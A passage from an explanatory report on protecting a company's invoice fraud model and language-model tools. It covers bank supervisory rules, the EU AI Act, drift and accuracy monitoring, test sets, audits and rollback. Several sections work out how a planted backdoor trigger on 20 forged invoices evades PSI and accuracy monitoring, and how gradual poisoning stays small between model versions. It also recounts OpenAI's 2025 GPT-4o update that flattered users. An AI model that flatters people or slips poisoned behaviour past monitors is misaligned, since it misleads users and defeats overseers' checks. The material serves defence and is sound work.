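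Steptoe reports that the OCC thinks validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for systems whose output varies, or whose behaviour changes when a vendor updates the model or someone edits a prompt. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that the framework encourages testing with adversarial inputs. The OCC also recognises that a system can run normally in the technical sense while doing harm, as a hijacked bot does, and suggests rate limits and automatic cut-offs. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that US regulators were already asking how banks limit their agents, approve their actions and shut them down.

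The United Kingdom has taken a broader approach since May 2024, when the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, which can include a language model's written answers. Banks should also consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. The authority expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for the framework, whereas US banks can depart from SR 26-2 without criticism.

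The next table treats the invoice company as a large bank subject to all three documents.

| Part | SR 26-2 | OCC's November framework | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | Covered | Mainly meant for other systems | Covered |
| Text classifier | Probably covered | Mainly meant for other systems | Covered |
| Language model for queries | Excluded | Covered | Probably covered |
| Bot | Excluded | Probably covered, since it can start payments | Not a model, but may need some of the same controls |

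### The population stability index

Monitoring usually includes a measure of drift, which is a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs compared with a reference period. A common one in banking is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it for the fraud model, the company divides the scores into bins, often ten that each held 10% of the invoices in the reference period. It then computes

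PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

where e is a bin's share of invoices in the reference period and a is its share now. A bin contributes nothing if its share stays the same and a positive amount if the share moves in either direction. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 calls for an investigation.

Suppose a software error moves 700 of the month's 10,000 invoices from the highest-scoring bin to the lowest. The highest bin's share falls from 10% to 3%, the lowest bin's rises from 10% to 17%, and the PSI rises to about 0.12, which is high enough to prompt a review. The index can also reveal crude poisoning that ruins a model, or a vendor's unannounced update. The company needs a fixed reference period for this, because a large change made in small steps can pass unnoticed if each month is compared only with the previous one.

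### Twenty triggered invoices in 10,000

Now suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor and sends 20 forged invoices with the trigger, which moves them from the highest-scoring bin to the lowest. The lowest bin grows from 10.0% to 10.2% and the highest shrinks to 9.8%, so

PSI = 0.002 · ln(1.02) + (−0.002) · ln(0.98) ≈ 0.00008

This is more than a thousand times below the 0.1 threshold. A stricter threshold would not help much, because the index also varies by chance. For B bins and two samples of n and m invoices from the same population, its average is roughly

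(B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m) = 9 × 2/10,000 = 0.0018

which is over 20 times the effect of the attack. If the company set the alarm at 0.0034, the level that chance exceeds in only one month in 20, the attacker would still have to move about 130 invoices to reach it. Ordinary seasonal changes would set it off much more often.

Accuracy is hardly more useful. If the fraud model is right about 98% of invoices, the standard error of its monthly accuracy is

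√(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) = 0.14 percentage points

Twenty wrong answers lower accuracy by at most 0.2 points, or about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone produces a drop at least that large in roughly one month in 13.

Forged invoices that get past a fraud model may not lower its measured accuracy at all, because the company can count a wrong answer only if it knows the right one. The records list undiscovered forgeries as legitimate invoices that the model correctly let through. Clerks mainly check invoices with high fraud scores, so most of the frauds the company knows about are ones the model had already flagged.

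The share of known frauds that the model flags is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Suppose 60 forged invoices arrive in a month and the model normally flags 90% of forgeries. If 20 of the 60 carry the trigger, that share falls to 60%. The company would notice the drop at once, provided it had found all 60 forgeries.

### Before a retrained model goes live

The company can keep a fixed test set of, say, 2,000 invoices with verified answers, including every confirmed forgery, and never train the model on it. A test set drawn from the latest corrections would contain some of the attacker's harmless invoices, and the poisoned model would score well on those. The company should store the fixed set where the people who retrain the model cannot edit it. The set will become outdated, so the company also needs to add newer invoices, but only ones it has checked against orders and deliveries.

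An untampered test set still lacks the trigger, but the company, unlike a penetration tester, has the training data in which the trigger must appear. It can list every phrase that occurs in at least ten training examples, nearly all from one supplier, and insert each into 100 known forgeries to see whether the fraud probability falls. With 300 such phrases, this takes 30,000 runs, which a small fraud model can complete in minutes. In the toy filter from the section on poisoning, the attacker's phrase would cut a forged invoice's fraud probability from 95% to 27%. Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses a similar idea but has to extract the training text from the model. The method can miss a trigger that combines several features, such as a phrase and a particular amount.

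The company should also run the new model and the previous one on the same invoices. This removes random variation between each month's invoices, so a validator can concentrate on the invoices where the two models disagree. If retraining changes the decision on 80 invoices and 15 of them come from one supplier, the validator has a reason to look at that supplier's training examples.

A patient attacker can keep the difference between successive versions small. If he adds five invoices a month to the toy filter's training data, the factor for his phrase rises from 1 to 6 in the first month but only from 46 to 51 in the tenth. Between the ninth and tenth versions, the odds would increase by only 11%. The validator should therefore also compare the new model with one at least a year old.

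These tests only help if a bad result can stop the release. The old model should stay in use until someone who did not train the new one has approved it. Even then, approval can fail. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the training had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its standard tests and a trial with some users looked good, and it released the update even though a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had attacked the model, but outside feedback had changed it in a way the standard tests did not measure.

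Waiting before training on corrections would also help. If the company uses only corrections at least 60 days old, its monthly comparison of payments with orders has time to expose forgeries that a clerk approved by mistake, but the fraud model learns about new kinds of fraud two months late.

Approving three models a month at four hours each takes 144 hours a year, or 5,760 euros at 40 euros an hour. The expected yearly loss from poisoned corrections in the company's threat model was only 1,000 euros. Approval is therefore worth its cost only if it also prevents accidental failures, such as a month of wrongly labelled data. Retraining every three months rather than monthly would reduce the cost to 1,920 euros a year.

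### After the payments

The 20 triggered invoices are 0.2% of the month's total, but they may be 20 of the 25 invoices from one supplier. If that supplier normally sends five a month, the change is obvious once somebody sorts the payments by supplier. For each supplier, the company can compare what it paid with what it ordered and received, and check how often the fraud model was wrong.

With 800 suppliers and a false-alarm rate of 1%, clerks would investigate about eight false alarms a month. An attacker could avoid the check by registering 20 suppliers and sending one invoice from each, so the company should also group suppliers that share a bank account, phone number or address. The case for these checks rests mainly on arithmetic, because published tests of them against a poisoned fraud model are hard to find.

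Random manual audits do not depend on the model's scores at all. If auditors pick m of the month's N invoices at random, each forgery has a chance of m/N of being among them, and the chance of picking at least one of 20 is about

1 − (1 − m/N)²⁰

| Invoices audited per month | Chance of picking at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 33% |
| 500 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

If the attack continues at the same rate for six months, auditing 200 invoices a month will pick at least one forgery with a probability of 91%. At ten minutes per invoice, this costs about 16,000 euros a year. Auditors can raise the probability without checking more invoices by drawing half the sample from those most useful to a thief. Suppose 400 invoices a month are for between 4,000 and 5,000 euros, and all the forgeries are among them. Auditing 100 of these each month would pick at least one forgery in six months with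 a probability above 99%. The other 100 should come from the remaining invoices, since an attacker who learns the rule can ask for less money.

Picking a forged invoice is only useful if the auditor recognises the forgery. The invoice itself may look perfect, so she has to check that the company ordered and received the goods, and perhaps telephone the supplier.

Tax authorities use random audits for a similar reason. The US Internal Revenue Service normally selects returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program also examines a random sample. The agency uses the results to estimate how much non-compliance it misses and to update the formulas that select other returns. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, links surprise audits to losses from employee fraud that are at least 50% lower. Other controls may explain part of this difference,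 since companies that carry out surprise audits are probably more careful in general.

### Returning to an earlier model

If a check reveals a poisoned model, the company needs an earlier version to restore. It should keep each approved model together with its training data, thresholds and the software that prepares its inputs, since an old model may give wrong answers with new software. The company should restore the last version from before the attacker's first poisoned example, which may have been added long before the first theft. In the toy example, that means going back ten months and losing everything the model has since learned about new frauds. The company could use the old model for a few days while it retrains a current one without the attacker's invoices, then repeat the phrase test on the retrained model.

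OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the earlier version of GPT-4o. A hasty rollback can also make things worse. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after an error in a software installation. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff had tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was correctly installed, which activated old, defective code on those servers too. Knight's case didn't involve a trained model or an attacker, but it is a good reason to rehearse a rollback on a test copy.

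The company depends on its vendor for the language model, and the vendor may withdraw old versions. National Law Review reports that the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give notice of material changes and whether the bank can test or stop using the system. The invoice company could ask for the same terms and rerun its fixed tests after every update.

A rollback also doesn't recover the stolen money. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework's other suggestions include records from which a bank can reconstruct what a system did, and procedures for reversing harmful actions. At the invoice company, the records should link each payment to the version of the fraud model that scored it. Once the company knows which versions were poisoned, it can rescore the invoices they handled with a clean model to look for other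 forgeries.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law deals with attacks on models more directly than SR 26-2. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The same duty covers adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. The list does not mention prompt injection, though a hidden instruction could count as an input designed to make a model make a mistake.

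The article sets no maximum attack success rate, and "where appropriate" leaves a lot open to dispute. But the article is binding, and a provider that violates it risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

The duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

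Most of the invoice system is not high-risk, but other back-office systems are.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and assigning account codes | No | Not on the Act's list |
| Scoring invoices for fraud | No | Not on the list, and the entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection |
| Answering suppliers' questions about payment | No | Not on the list |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Recruitment |
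| Deciding on promotion or dismissal | Yes | Management of workers |
| Scoring a private customer's credit | Yes | Creditworthiness of individuals |
| Scoring a company's credit | Usually no | The entry covers only individuals |

An exception covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task or otherwise do not materially influence a decision. It never covers a tool that profiles job applicants, but it might cover one that converts their CVs to a standard layout.

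If a high-risk system keeps learning in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. An unplanned change that affects compliance may require a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment do not. The CV-screening system in NIST's draft outline, which updates its model after interviews and hires, would have to meet these requirements before a provider could sell it in the EU. The company's fraud model learns in much the same way, but Article 15 does not apply to it, so the company has to decide for itself how much a month's corrections may change it.
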